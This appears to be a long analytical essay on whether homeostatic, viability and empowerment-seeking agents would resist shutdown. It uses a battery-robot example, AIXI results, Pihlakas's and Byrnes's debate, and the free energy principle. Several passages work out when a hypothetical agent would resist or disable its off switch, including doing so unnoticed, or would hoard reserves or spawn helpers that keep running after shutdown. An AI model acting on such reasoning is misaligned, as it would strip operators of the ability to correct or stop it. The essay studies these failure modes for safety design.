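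An agent already at its set-point loses nothing by being shut down. An agent below its set-point has a reason to recover first, but no reason to resist after that. A robot that knows a shutdown is coming can recharge beforehand.

This pattern depends on the robot's model of what happens after shutdown. If it predicts that its battery will drain to zero while off, and its objective counts the change, then shutting down at a charge of 50 would eventually raise its drive from 0 to 50. If it discounts the future only slightly, it would resist shutdown even when its drive is 0.

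Resistance could also be strongest in the middle of a repair. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with this kind of reward may temporarily accept a larger deviation to reduce the total later. Their example is a fever, which raises the body above its normal temperature but helps it fight an infection. A robot might similarly let its battery run low to finish repairing its charger. If someone switched it off halfway through, the formula would hold the charge at its low value and omit the recovery that was about to follow.

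The extension also shows that the two goals in Keramati and Gutkin's proof can lead to different behaviour when shutdown is possible. Collecting the most reward and minimising the sum of deviations lead to the same behaviour on paths that end at the set-point. But if the sum of deviations stops accumulating at shutdown, an agent that minimises it prefers to shut down immediately, however hungry it is, while an agent that collects rewards for getting closer to the set-point prefers to recover first.

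### Why a constant can reverse the preference

A score of zero for being off means something different in each of these examples. It is the best possible result when the agent is penalized for deviation, the same as no change when it is rewarded for getting closer, and the worst possible result when it earns a point per step. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes assigning zero value to everything after an episode (one run of the task) ends as standard practice in reinforcement learning. This can make an agent with positive rewards avoid an ending that counts as success, or an agent with negative rewards seek an ending that counts as failure.

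*DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for learning algorithms, includes a simple check for this problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. In one version every reward is +1, so the agent should keep going, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should stop. An algorithm that always gives states negative rewards will stop early in both versions, so passing the second alone doesn't show that it learned the rewards correctly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes one remedy, having the agent also learn a reward for the final state instead of leaving it at zero.

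Engineers sometimes want the bias. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to move, adds a constant positive reward at each step to discourage episodes from ending too early. In one simulated task in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that received a reward of 1 − f per step, where f was a penalty for effort, had a survival score of 0.691. A second agent, trained only to survive, scored 0.683. In this task, the constant 1 gave the first agent about as much pressure to survive as an explicit survival goal.

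The battery robot shows how adding a constant can reverse an agent's preference. If the designer changes the squared-deviation rule to add 200 points for every step the robot runs, staying on scores +1,000 instead of −1,000, while being off still scores 0, so the robot now resists shutdown. The bonus doesn't change the robot's choice between two ways of running for all ten steps, because both receive the same bonus. A designer who tested the robot only while it was running would see no difference between the two versions.

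Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and acts to maximise expected reward. No real computer could run it. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, for example, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of never observing anything again.

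They prove that this is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 and that the agent can never leave. The agent behaves as though death were worth 0, even if nobody wrote that number into its design.

The next two theorems concern a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative, it will not take an action that is certain to kill it immediately if another action has a nonzero value. If its rewards are all negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Moving the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here the choices change because the reward for death stays at 0 while all the others move.

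By this result, an agent that is only penalized for deviating from its set-point would seek death, as long as it never sits exactly at that point. One that earns a point for every viable step would avoid death. Keramati and Gutkin's reward can be positive or negative, so neither theorem shows what their agent would do.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent designed this way would have a reason to destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of making itself more and more intelligent. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to shut itself down is a significant design challenge. The battery robot that counts penalties only while running does not prefer the off button to other ways of stopping, so if nobody presses the button, it might pull out its own battery or drive down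 the stairs.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with death. It could instead mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. On this reading, the agent doesn't know what happens next, and one option is to assume the worst.

One of their examples shows how much this matters. An agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, and a risky action, which has a 50 per cent chance of ending everything and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The first reward counts at half its value, the second at a quarter, and so on. If the end is worth 0, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe.

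Suppose the agent assumes the worst about the missing future. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst it can imagine is a reward of 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this assumption raises the value of taking the risk. That value becomes 4/3, which is more than the safe policy is worth. Pessimism makes this agent take more risks because a reward of 1 is better than the 0 it would get if the end meant death.

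An agent's estimate of its own risk can also become too low. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a danger. It can never observe its own death, so it never gets decisive evidence against this. In the long run, its estimated chance of dying on its actual course of action goes to zero, even if the true chance doesn't. It may still correctly believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

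The same reasoning applies to the battery robot if leaving its limits is fatal. Suppose it starts out believing its environment is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 1 per cent risk per step of pushing it outside them. At first, it estimates its chance of staying within its limits for ten steps at about 0.952. After it survives 300 steps, that estimate rises to about 0.996, even if the 1 per cent risk is real. If being off counts as staying within the limits and scores 1, the robot still prefers shutdown, but the preference weakens the longer it survives.

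## What the agent does to stay within bounds: reserves, control and delegated work

The battery robot's attitude to its off switch depends on how its objective scores being off. But most of the time nobody is about to press the switch, and the robot is just keeping its charge within limits. To do that, it might collect spare batteries, keep people away from its charger, or write a program to guard the charger. Any of these could make the robot harder to switch off later, even if it did them for other reasons.

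### Having enough

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that homeostatic goals make an AI system safer because there is such a thing as enough. A paperclip maximiser can always gain from one more paperclip, but an agent with homeostatic goals can satisfy all of them and stop. One simple way to score such an agent's situation is

score = −Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

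Here xᵢ is the current level of the i-th quantity, xᵢ* is its set-point, and the weight wᵢ reflects its importance. The quantities can lie outside the agent's body. One might be the number of paperclips in a box, and another the number of people the agent has harmed, with a set-point of zero.

Squaring the deviations makes the agent attend to whatever is furthest from its set-point. Suppose the robot's charge is 10 units off and its motor temperature is 2 degrees off, with both weighted 1. Bringing the charge one unit closer improves the score by 19, because the penalty falls from 100 to 81. Bringing the temperature one degree closer improves it by only 3. The last unit of charge improves it by only 1. Pihlakas points out that eating twice as much doesn't make up for having nothing to drink, but an agent that simply added up rewards for charge and coolness could neglect one and keep increasing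 the other.

The formula also penalises excess, so it is stricter than "mild optimisation", the idea that an agent should not pursue its goal as hard as it can.

Pihlakas expects an agent like this to rest when its needs are met. Given the task of making 100 paperclips, it would make roughly 100 and then stop looking for improvements. If it did something harmful, the damage would probably stay local. It would have no strong reason to stop people from giving it new tasks. Its designer could also give it goals such as being agreeable and not harming its operators, though Pihlakas would still let it offer a few honest counterarguments.

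But the formula limits only what the agent can gain. The best possible score is 0, while a deviation of 1,000 scores −1,000,000, so an agent that predicts a possible large deviation can have a lot to lose. The formula also scores only a single moment. An agent that considers just its present score can stop acting once it reaches its set-point, but one that adds up its predicted scores over the next thousand steps may still have plenty to do there, because its charge could fall later.

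Pihlakas recognises part of this problem. He notes that a need can be limited at any one time but not across time, as when someone has had enough novelty for today but wants more tomorrow. In an addendum, he grants that some means to an end, such as money or guarantees against future risks, may have no natural limit, but he expects diminishing returns to keep them in check.

### How much precaution is enough

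Suppose the robot has a 1 per cent chance of leaving its limits at each step. Its chance of staying within them for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it cuts the risk per step to 0.1 per cent, its chance of staying within them rises to 90 per cent. The table extends the calculation to a much longer horizon.

| Risk per step | Chance of lasting 100 steps | Chance of lasting 10,000 steps |
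|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 90% |

Over 100 steps, the returns diminish as Pihlakas says. Cutting the risk per step from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises the agent's chance of staying within bounds by 54 percentage points. The next tenfold cut adds about 9 points, and the one after that adds less than 1. Over 10,000 steps, that third cut, from 0.01 to 0.001 per cent, adds about 54 points. Each time the designer makes the horizon ten times longer, one more tenfold cut in risk adds about 54 points.

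A robot that faces the same small risk of leaving its limits at every step will eventually leave them. To have any chance of staying within them for ever, it must keep reducing that risk. For example, if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves at every step, the robot has about a 98 per cent chance of never leaving its limits.

Reserves are one way to lower the risk. Suppose that at each step the robot gains one unit of energy with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4. If its storage is unlimited and it starts with n units, the chance that it will ever run out is (2/3)ⁿ. That is 13 per cent with 5 units, 1.7 per cent with 10, and 0.03 per cent with 20. Each extra starting unit cuts the remaining risk by a third, but never to zero.

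The robot's homeostatic objective penalises excess charge in its own battery but not a stockpile of spare batteries, which the robot can draw on whenever its charge drops. To limit hoarding, the designer would have to add spare batteries, and anything else that could serve as a reserve, to the quantities the objective regulates.

The effort of storing can also stop the hoarding. Suppose running out carries a penalty of 25,000 points, the same as ten steps at zero charge, and storing a unit takes effort worth 1 point. The robot should keep storing until another unit would reduce its expected loss by less than 1 point, which happens at 23 units. If storing a unit takes effort worth only a tenth of a point, it should stop at 28. Cutting the effort to a tenth adds just five units, which supports Pihlakas. If storage takes no effort, though, the robot never has a reason to stop.

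### Reducing a risk or minimising it

People disagree about whether a homeostatic agent that plans ahead differs from a maximiser. Critics argue that if an agent has been pushed out of balance and tries to make this less likely to happen again, it is a maximiser whose goal is balance. If it only returns to its set-point, they say, it won't be powerful, because power means steering distant parts of the world towards a chosen state.

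Defenders describe an agent that fits neither half of the dilemma. It uses a model to predict its future readings. When a predicted reading falls outside acceptable bounds, the agent acts until the prediction is acceptable again, then turns to something else.

Suppose the robot looks 100 steps ahead and accepts up to a 5 per cent chance of leaving its limits in that time. At a risk of 1 per cent per step, its chance of leaving them is 63 per cent, so it acts to reduce the risk. Once it has cut the risk to 0.05 per cent per step, the chance is 4.9 per cent and it stops, whereas a robot that minimised its risk would keep reducing it.

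The critics' argument assumes that an agent concerned about a risk always prefers less of it. This is true of a robot that scores a plan by the probability of staying within limits, and of one that adds up predicted penalties. It isn't true of a robot that accepts any risk below a threshold, which has no preference between risks of 4.9 per cent and 0.1 per cent if both are below it. The defenders' argument assumes that the threshold survives training and any later changes, and that the agent can get the risk below it.

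The robot may be unable to reach its target level of risk. If it faces a risk of 0.1 per cent per step that it can't reduce, its chance of leaving its limits over 100 steps never falls below 9.5 per cent. It will then keep trying to reduce its risk as long as it sees anything that might help. Pihlakas describes a similar problem for an agent with several goals. A goal that the agent can't reach stays the furthest from its target and takes up all the agent's attention, so the agent sometimes has to give a goal up.

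A threshold also does less to prevent resistance to shutdown than to prevent endless precaution. Suppose the robot's objective counts being off as outside its limits, and the robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that someone will switch it off. That is far above the 5 per cent threshold, so the robot has a reason to prevent the shutdown, just as a minimiser would. It would resist an operator who had decided to press the button, but not one who was very unlikely to press it.

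Critics and defenders also disagree about what training would produce. Critics expect a trained system to have some parts that respond to immediate needs and others that respond to long-term consequences. They expect the long-term parts to determine any decision that matters only in the long term. Defenders answer that training strengthens a tendency only if it has brought reward, so a tendency that rarely matters should stay weak.

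Critics also argue that if many kinds of agent compete, the ones that try hardest to last will be the ones that do. Defenders agree, but say that a homeostatic agent already tries to maintain the conditions for its survival and would gain nothing from an extra goal with no end date. This may address the worry that an agent would pursue a goal such as making paperclips without limit, but it is a poor reply to the worry about shutdown, because the same competition would favour robots that keep lowering their risk over robots that stop once it reaches 5 per cent.

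Defenders say the main practical advantage of homeostatic agents is that people can foresee when one will turn against them. A thirsty agent is dangerous to anyone blocking its way to water, but much less so after it has drunk. By contrast, a maximiser might cooperate for decades and then defect because of a calculation about the distant future. Critics reply that anyone who can predict an agent this well can also exploit it, for example by tampering with the quantities it regulates or the sensors that measure them.

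### A helper without the restraint

Commenting on Pihlakas's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different objection, that a mildly optimising agent may build a strongly optimising one. He imagines a lazy AI whose only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant, so it won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty.

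A lazy AI can, however, rent server time, copy its own code and remove the part of the copy that makes it lazy. The copy will then work tirelessly to raise the probability that the bin holds the right number of paperclips from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent and beyond. The original gets a small benefit for almost no effort. Byrnes compares this to someone in debt who can't concentrate well enough to hold down a desk job and so decides to take Adderall, a stimulant. He thinks having several goals doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can pursue its other goals while the copy works on this one.

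Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, and he regards homeostasis as only one of several properties a safe agent needs. But he disputes that creating the helper has no downside. The original agent is responsible for what its helper does, so it should consider the side effects before launching the helper. A properly built helper would also share the original's other goals and recognise diminishing returns, so it would eventually leave the walls alone and do something else. He adds that whoever ordered the paperclips probably wants to take them away, in which case there is no reason to keep exactly 100 in the bin for ever.

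This reply works only if the side effects matter to the original agent. Pihlakas imagines an agent whose goals include not harming its operators. If the agent predicts that its helper will lock them out of the building, it has a reason not to build the helper, or to build it differently. The battery robot has no such goal, so a helper's effects on people matter to it only if they affect its own charge or temperature.

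An agent's restraint is more likely to survive delegation if the designer puts it into the agent's goals for the world instead of its distaste for work. The AI in Byrnes's example holds back because effort is unpleasant to it, and it can avoid the effort by getting something else to do the work. Another agent might hold back because it wants its operators to be able to get into the building. If that agent copies itself and removes only the laziness, the copy will still want the operators to get in.

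A threshold wouldn't stop the robot from building a helper either. Suppose it accepts a 5 per cent risk and has two ways to get below that. Fitting a lock to the charger room would take 5 points of effort and bring the risk down to 4 per cent. Writing a helper to guard the charger by any available means would take 1 point of effort and bring the risk down to 0.001 per cent. Both are good enough, so the robot picks the one that takes less effort, which here is also the more extreme. If someone then switches the robot off, the helper may keep running.

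Another commenter thought Pihlakas's approach was a good way to design agents that have roughly human intelligence and speed and can't copy themselves in large numbers. On that view, the designer has to limit copying by some means other than the homeostatic goals.

### Close to the limit

The robots discussed so far have time to prepare. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study what happens when an agent is about to run out of resources. Their agent maximises reward, and its rewards also go into a budget. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. It can never lose more than it has, so an agent with a budget of 1 that suffers a loss of 10 is only 1 worse off. They call this limited liability.

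The cap on losses encourages the agent to gamble, while the prospect of future rewards encourages it to play safe. With a large enough budget, neither matters, and the agent picks whichever action has the highest average reward. With a small budget, it tends to put survival first when it has a lot of time left and to gamble when it has little.

They illustrate this with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin pays $10 or loses $10 with equal probability, so it is worth nothing on average. A player with $1 and three rounds left should still start with gold, because the best strategy from there ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds left, the player should start with silver, because choosing silver every time leaves $11 for certain, while choosing gold once and then silver leaves $10 on average.

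Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on the game. Three models trained to reason at length (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one, but switched to silver in the short game when prompted to answer quickly. The two models without this training chose silver in both games. The test was small and informal, and the models were prompted to seek the highest expected return, but the results suggest that better reasoning can make a system more likely to gamble when it is close to ruin.

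Another of their examples involves a form of shutdown. An AI assistant earns points for satisfying a person, who will end the conversation if the total falls to zero. The assistant has 10 points and one answer left to give. A moderate answer has a 90 per cent chance of earning 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20. An extremely detailed answer has a 95 per cent chance of earning 10 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100. The moderate answer is better for the person, averaging 7 points against 4.5. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, so for it the moderate answer averages 8 points and the extremely detailed one 9. It therefore gives the extremely detailed answer.

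Increasing the penalty for the worst outcome doesn't help, because the assistant never loses more than 10 points from it. The designer would have to increase the reward for a safer answer instead.

A homeostatic objective can produce the same pattern, even though the battery robot isn't trying to accumulate anything. Suppose the robot's penalty is the square of the difference between its charge and 50, and it reads its charge as zero when off. It has 5 units left and can either gain one unit for certain or take an even chance of gaining or losing 10. If it looks only one step ahead, the safe choice leaves it with 6 units and a penalty of 44², or 1,936. The gamble leaves it with 15 units or none, for an average penalty of about 1,863. It should gamble, because its charge can't fall below zero and so losing takes away only 5 units. With 30 units it should play safe, since the penalty is then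 361 for the safe choice and an average of 500 for the gamble.

If the robot plans further ahead, it should play safe even at 5 units. Suppose it looks ten steps ahead, gains one unit at every later step if it is still running, and stays at zero if it runs out. The safe choice then gives a total penalty of 15,685, while the gamble averages about 17,193.

A viability objective can make the robot even more reckless. Suppose the doomed robot, with four units of charge and six steps to go, passes another machine and has one chance in twenty of taking its charge. Under its objective, the robot should try, even if the attempt would probably wreck the other machine. It would also have nothing to lose by resisting a person who came to switch it off at that moment.

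A robot with a short planning horizon will gamble when its charge is low. A longer horizon avoids this, but the robot will then build up reserves and, by Thornley's Third Theorem, give up more to influence its shutdown button. The designer can instead keep the horizon short and the robot well charged, which avoids the gambling at least while the charger works.

### Measuring control

An agent that can't foresee which dangers it will face might prepare by keeping as many options open as possible. Researchers measure this with empowerment, the amount of influence an agent's actions can have on what it later observes. The usual formula is

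empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's action, S is what it later observes, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that each reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a certain result, the formula reduces to the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

Suppose the robot stands in the middle of an open floor and can move one square in any of four directions. It can reach four different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so there are three possible results and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When it is off, every "action" has the same result, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

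Unreliable motors also lower empowerment. If the robot has two possible moves and each has a 10% chance of producing the other instead, its empowerment is 0.53 bits rather than 1.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a homeostatic agent has good reason to seek empowerment. Their definition of empowerment also includes how well the agent can predict the results of its actions. A physical agent drifts towards breakdown unless it acts to prevent this. In a large and changing world it can't list the threats in advance, so it does best to control whatever might matter and to avoid getting stuck. An agent in a terminal state has no empowerment, and an agent with more empowerment has, on average, more ways to avoid such a state.

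The qualification "on average" is important. Suppose the robot's charger is at the end of a corridor, where the robot can either stay or leave, so its empowerment over one step is 1 bit. Its empowerment is 2 bits in the hall outside. A robot that maximises empowerment over a single step will leave the charger for the hall, however low its battery is. If it looks far enough ahead, it will return before its battery runs out, because an empty battery would leave it with no options. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that this horizon, how far ahead the robot looks, makes a large difference, and they have long horizons in mind.

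Seeking empowerment can also turn a limited goal into an unlimited one. To stay within its limits, the robot only needs enough control over its surroundings to keep its battery charged. But it can always raise its empowerment by opening another door or taking over another machine. If the designer makes empowerment the robot's goal, the robot will seek more control even when its battery is in no danger. Control is then a goal in itself, so an assurance that someone will always keep the battery charged won't stop the robot from seeking more.

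### From control to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that the same drive will lead agents to care about others. They argue that an agent with a long horizon has a reason to keep useful partners in good condition, because other agents can widen or narrow the range of futures it can reach. Agents that pool resources and information can often do things that none of them could do alone. They also suggest that an agent may come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself if it draws the line between itself and the world according to what it can predict and coordinate with.

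They cite two sets of simulations in support. In one, agents tried to keep the variety of their future actions and states as large as possible. They went straight to food when their energy was low and explored when it wasn't. One agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that a "pet" could move more. Nobody had given it a goal of helping, but its model of its own situation included the pet's states. In the other set, two agents each had to maintain their own internal balance. Being able to observe its partner's condition wasn't enough to make an agent help; it helped only when the designers included the partner's deviation from balance in its own drive.

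The second result counts against the more hopeful version of the argument, because the agent helped its partner only when the designers built the partner's needs into it. Sharing a dangerous world and being able to see that the partner was in trouble weren't enough. Pihlakas would likewise build operators' needs into an agent to keep it from harming them.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect an agent that has learned what irreversible means to become cautious about drastic steps and to avoid gambles it can't undo, even highly rewarding ones. This may be true of an agent with plenty of charge and a long horizon, though the coin game shows how it can fail near the limit. The same caution could also make the agent resist shutdown if its model represents being off as permanent, because accepting shutdown would then be the most drastic step it could take.

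### Whether wanting control means opposing an operator

An operator with an off switch reduces the robot's empowerment by making the results of its actions less certain. Suppose the robot can reach four squares, but there is a 25 per cent chance that the operator will switch it off before it moves, whatever it tries to do. Its empowerment falls by a quarter, from 2 bits to 1.5. Disabling the switch would raise it back to 2.

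But the operator may also open doors and carry out repairs. Suppose the robot can reach four places by itself and eight with the operator's help. On its own, it has 2 bits. With a helpful operator who switches it off 10 per cent of the time, it has an average of 2.7 bits, nine tenths of 3. The robot is better off with the operator as long as the chance of shutdown is below one in three.

The robot would do better still, at 3 bits, with the operator's help and no switch. It should not disable the switch if the operator would notice and leave. By the same calculation, it should disable the switch if it could do so unnoticed or if it no longer needed the operator's help.

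Who controls the switch also matters. If the robot can switch itself off, being off becomes a fifth result it can bring about, in addition to the existing four, and its empowerment rises from 2 bits to 2.32. A robot that maximises empowerment over the next step would therefore choose to have an off switch, provided that nobody else could use it.

How hard the robot tries to prevent shutdown also depends on whether it expects someone to turn it back on. On an open floor, it can finish ten moves on any of 121 squares, which gives it 6.92 bits of empowerment. If someone switches it off for the first eight steps and then on again, it has two moves left and can reach nine squares, which gives it 3.17 bits. The pause removes more than half of its empowerment over ten steps, while permanent shutdown would remove all of it. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent both, but will go to less trouble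 to prevent the pause.

An agent might also value other agents' empowerment. Suppose the robot adds the operator's empowerment to its own, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the operator will use the off switch. Control over whether the robot runs gives the operator 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot looks one step ahead, the working switch reduces its own empowerment by only half a bit, so it should leave the switch alone. If it looks ten steps ahead on the open floor, and shutdown would come before the first move, the switch reduces its empowerment by a quarter of 6.92 bits, or 1.73. The robot should then disable the switch, unless the switch now gives the operator more empowerment too. The designer could give the operator's empowerment more weight, but would have to keep increasing that weight as the robot became more capable.

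## What the free energy principle says about survival

So far, whether the battery robot resists shutdown has depended on the score its designer gave to being off. The free energy principle might seem to make that score irrelevant. The principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed mainly to explain brains and other living systems, is that we can describe anything that persists as keeping its sensory states unsurprising. If being switched off would be a surprise, then perhaps any machine that persists will resist shutdown.

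### Surprise, Markov blankets and free energy

Surprise here is a number, not a feeling:

surprise = −ln p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of finding this particular thing in state s. If the robot's charge is within its limits 99 per cent of the time, being within them has a surprise of 0.01 and being outside them has a surprise of 4.6. The same state can be ordinary for one thing and surprising for another. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, give the example of being underwater, which is normal for a fish but rare for a person.

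Average surprise is entropy, which measures how widely a thing's states are spread out. A thing with low average surprise therefore keeps returning to a small set of states. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) connects this to homeostasis.

To talk about a thing's states, we have to decide which states belong to it. The free energy principle does this with a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the inside from the outside statistically:

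p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

In words, once we know the state of the blanket, knowing the state of the inside doesn't help us predict the outside. The blanket consists of sensory states, such as the readings of the robot's camera, and active states, such as the positions of its motors. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) counts a single cell's surface membrane as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it as active.

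An agent usually can't calculate its own surprise, because it would have to consider every outside cause that could have produced what it senses. Variational free energy is a substitute that it can calculate:

free energy = surprise + gap between the agent's belief and the correct belief

The gap is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its charger works. A working charger leaves it with a low reading 10 per cent of the time, and a broken one 90 per cent of the time. The overall probability of a low reading is therefore 0.18, which gives a surprise of 1.71. After a low reading, the robot should believe there is a 50 per cent chance that the charger works. If it remains 90 per cent sure, its free energy is 2.08. Correcting that belief reduces free energy to 1.71. To reduce it further, the robot has to act so that its next reading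 is normal, which has a surprise of only 0.20. Active inference is a model of agents that perceive and act by minimising free energy in this way.

### From lasting to behaving "as if"

Many biological theories ask what things must do in order to exist. Friston's question is the reverse: if things exist, what must they do?

His argument starts with a system that moves according to some rule while random fluctuations push it around. Alone, the fluctuations would scatter it over more and more states. If the system persists, in the sense that the probabilities of its states stay the same over the period of interest, its own motion must be countering the scatter. Mathematically, this motion has one part that carries the system towards more probable states and another that circulates among equally probable ones. More probable states are less surprising, so the first part reduces surprise.

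The next step adds a Markov blanket. For each sensory state, there is a most likely internal state and a range of more or less likely outside states. Friston treats the internal state as if it encoded a belief about those outside states. If that belief is defined to be correct, the gap in the formula is zero and free energy equals surprise. We can then describe the system's internal states and actions as minimising free energy.

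The thermostat that keeps a bath at 37°C shows how much of this is redescription. Suppose random draughts disturb the water, and the thermostat brings the temperature back at a rate of k times its distance d from 37°C. Over time, the temperatures form a bell curve around 37°C with some variance v, and the surprise of a temperature is

d²/(2v) + a constant

Surprise here is a squared deviation, like the homeostatic penalties in earlier examples. Its slope is d/v, so moving back at a rate of kd is the same as moving down the slope of surprise at kv times its steepness. But we learned which temperatures were surprising by recording where the bath spent its time. If someone had set the dial to 40°C, 40°C would have been the least surprising temperature, and the same argument would have worked.

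### A description and a recipe

As a description, the free energy principle applies to whatever persists. Friston and colleagues call it almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which gives no instructions for throwing a ball. The earlier paper *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) claims only that we can always read a system settling into a steady state as approximately minimising free energy, not that the system actually does so.

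If staff switch the robot off for eight hours every night, it is off for a third of the time, so being off has a surprise of only 1.1. Regular shutdown is then part of the pattern that persists. A robot that has been off for only one hour in 10,000 has a surprise of 9.2 when off, but this only summarises its past. If someone switches it off for good and it does nothing to stop them, this does not contradict the principle. The robot no longer meets the condition that its old pattern persists, and being off is now its new and very stable pattern.

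The free energy principle describes what a surviving system looks like, but we can't infer from that description whether a given machine will act to preserve itself. A machine might last because it resists shutdown, because people like it and keep it running, or because nobody has switched it off yet. The probability of being off could be equally low in all three cases.

The principle can also be used to build agents. An engineer writes a generative model, which gives the joint probability of observations and their outside causes, and then builds a system that minimises free energy under that model. Friston and colleagues describe the model's probabilities as defining the steady state that the system should reach. These probabilities include a preference prior, the probability distribution over observations that the engineer wants the agent to bring about.

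On this reading, a designer can give the same hardware either number, 1.1 or 9.2, by writing in a probability of one third or one in 10,000 for observations of being off, so the numbers no longer measure the robot's past. The second robot may well have a reason to resist shutdown, but that reason would come from the number the designer chose. How strongly it resists also depends on how it scores its plans. Active inference agents score theirs using a quantity called expected free energy.

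### People who court danger

The principle sounds more like a prediction when Friston applies it to living things: "avoid surprises and you will last longer" (quoted in Nave 2022, *Every body's gotta eat*).

An older objection is that if animals minimized surprise, they would spend their lives in dark rooms, where nothing unexpected happens. Defenders answer that an animal whose model of the world contains light, food and other animals would find a dark room surprising and leave it.

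In 2022 a critic raised the opposite problem. Some people eat laundry detergent capsules or set themselves on fire for an audience on social media. Some dangerous behaviour in other animals is easier to explain. Male praying mantises risk being eaten when they mate, and some ants burst their own bodies to kill rivals, but these behaviours are typical of their species. The human "daredevils" are unusual among humans, have often never tried the stunt before, and gain no obvious biological benefit from it.

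The critic also suggests three possible replies, as starting points for research:

- Daredevils may have faulty beliefs about the risk. Someone who has only watched a stunt on video has seen the excitement but hasn't felt the pain.
- They may be trying to learn something. A motorcyclist who wonders whether he can jump a canyon could ask a physicist, but only the jump would settle whether he himself can do it.
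- Their dopamine system may respond weakly, so that they need stronger stimulation than other people. As they get used to each stunt, they move on to a more dangerous one.

These replies are psychologically plausible, and the first two could be checked by asking people what they expected to happen. But each one defends the principle by attributing a different model to the daredevil, in which the stunt looks safe, informative or pleasantly exciting. Whether an agent that avoids surprise also avoids danger therefore depends on the details of its model, and so does whether a machine that avoids surprise would resist being switched off.

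### Pendulums, power grids and bacteria

Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the way living things maintain themselves, object that the principle covers too much. A pendulum returns to rest after a push, and we can describe this as avoiding surprise too. Nave argues that a theory that treats pendulums and people alike can't explain why only people actively work to continue existing. She traces the problem to Ashby, who thought organisms differed from pendulums only in having more complex mechanisms for regaining stability.

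Nave's main example is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which forecasts demand and adjusts supply to hold the network at 400 kilovolts. The centre runs on electricity, so in a weak sense it depends on its own success. But if the power fails, its copper wires and transistors stay intact, and it can carry on once the power returns. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding its unstable membrane and enzymes. If it goes without energy for long enough, it falls apart and can't be restarted. Nave argues that only systems that have to keep rebuilding themselves in this way have their own existence as a goal.

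Like the control centre, the battery robot is not harmed by being off, so on Nave's view it has no stake of its own in staying on. This is a reason to doubt that self-regulation alone would make a machine resist shutdown. But a robot whose designer scored being off as extremely bad might still lock the door to prevent shutdown, whether or not the goal was truly its own.

Kiverstein and colleagues accept that the principle applies to pendulums, but they think enactivists should use it anyway. They distinguish "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam affect each other through it until they swing in step. We can describe each as inferring the other's motion, but neither can do anything to change its situation. An adaptive agent can compare courses of action and choose one for its expected results. In a simulation they discuss, an artificial bacterium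 could swim forward or tumble to change direction. It tumbled while doing so gave it useful information, then swam towards food once swimming had the higher expected value.

In their view, enactivism explains where an agent's needs and values come from but has few formal models, while the free energy principle has formal models but doesn't explain why anything matters to the agent. They propose building artificial agents with self-sustaining habits, which would give the agents something of their own to maintain.

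Other enactivists think the two are incompatible. They argue that a system that always returns to the same steady state loses its history, whereas organisms change which states are normal for them, for example by learning skills or undergoing metamorphosis. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent that balances exploring against using what it knows may never settle into one state, and so may keep its history. They acknowledge that they know of no formal models that show this yet.

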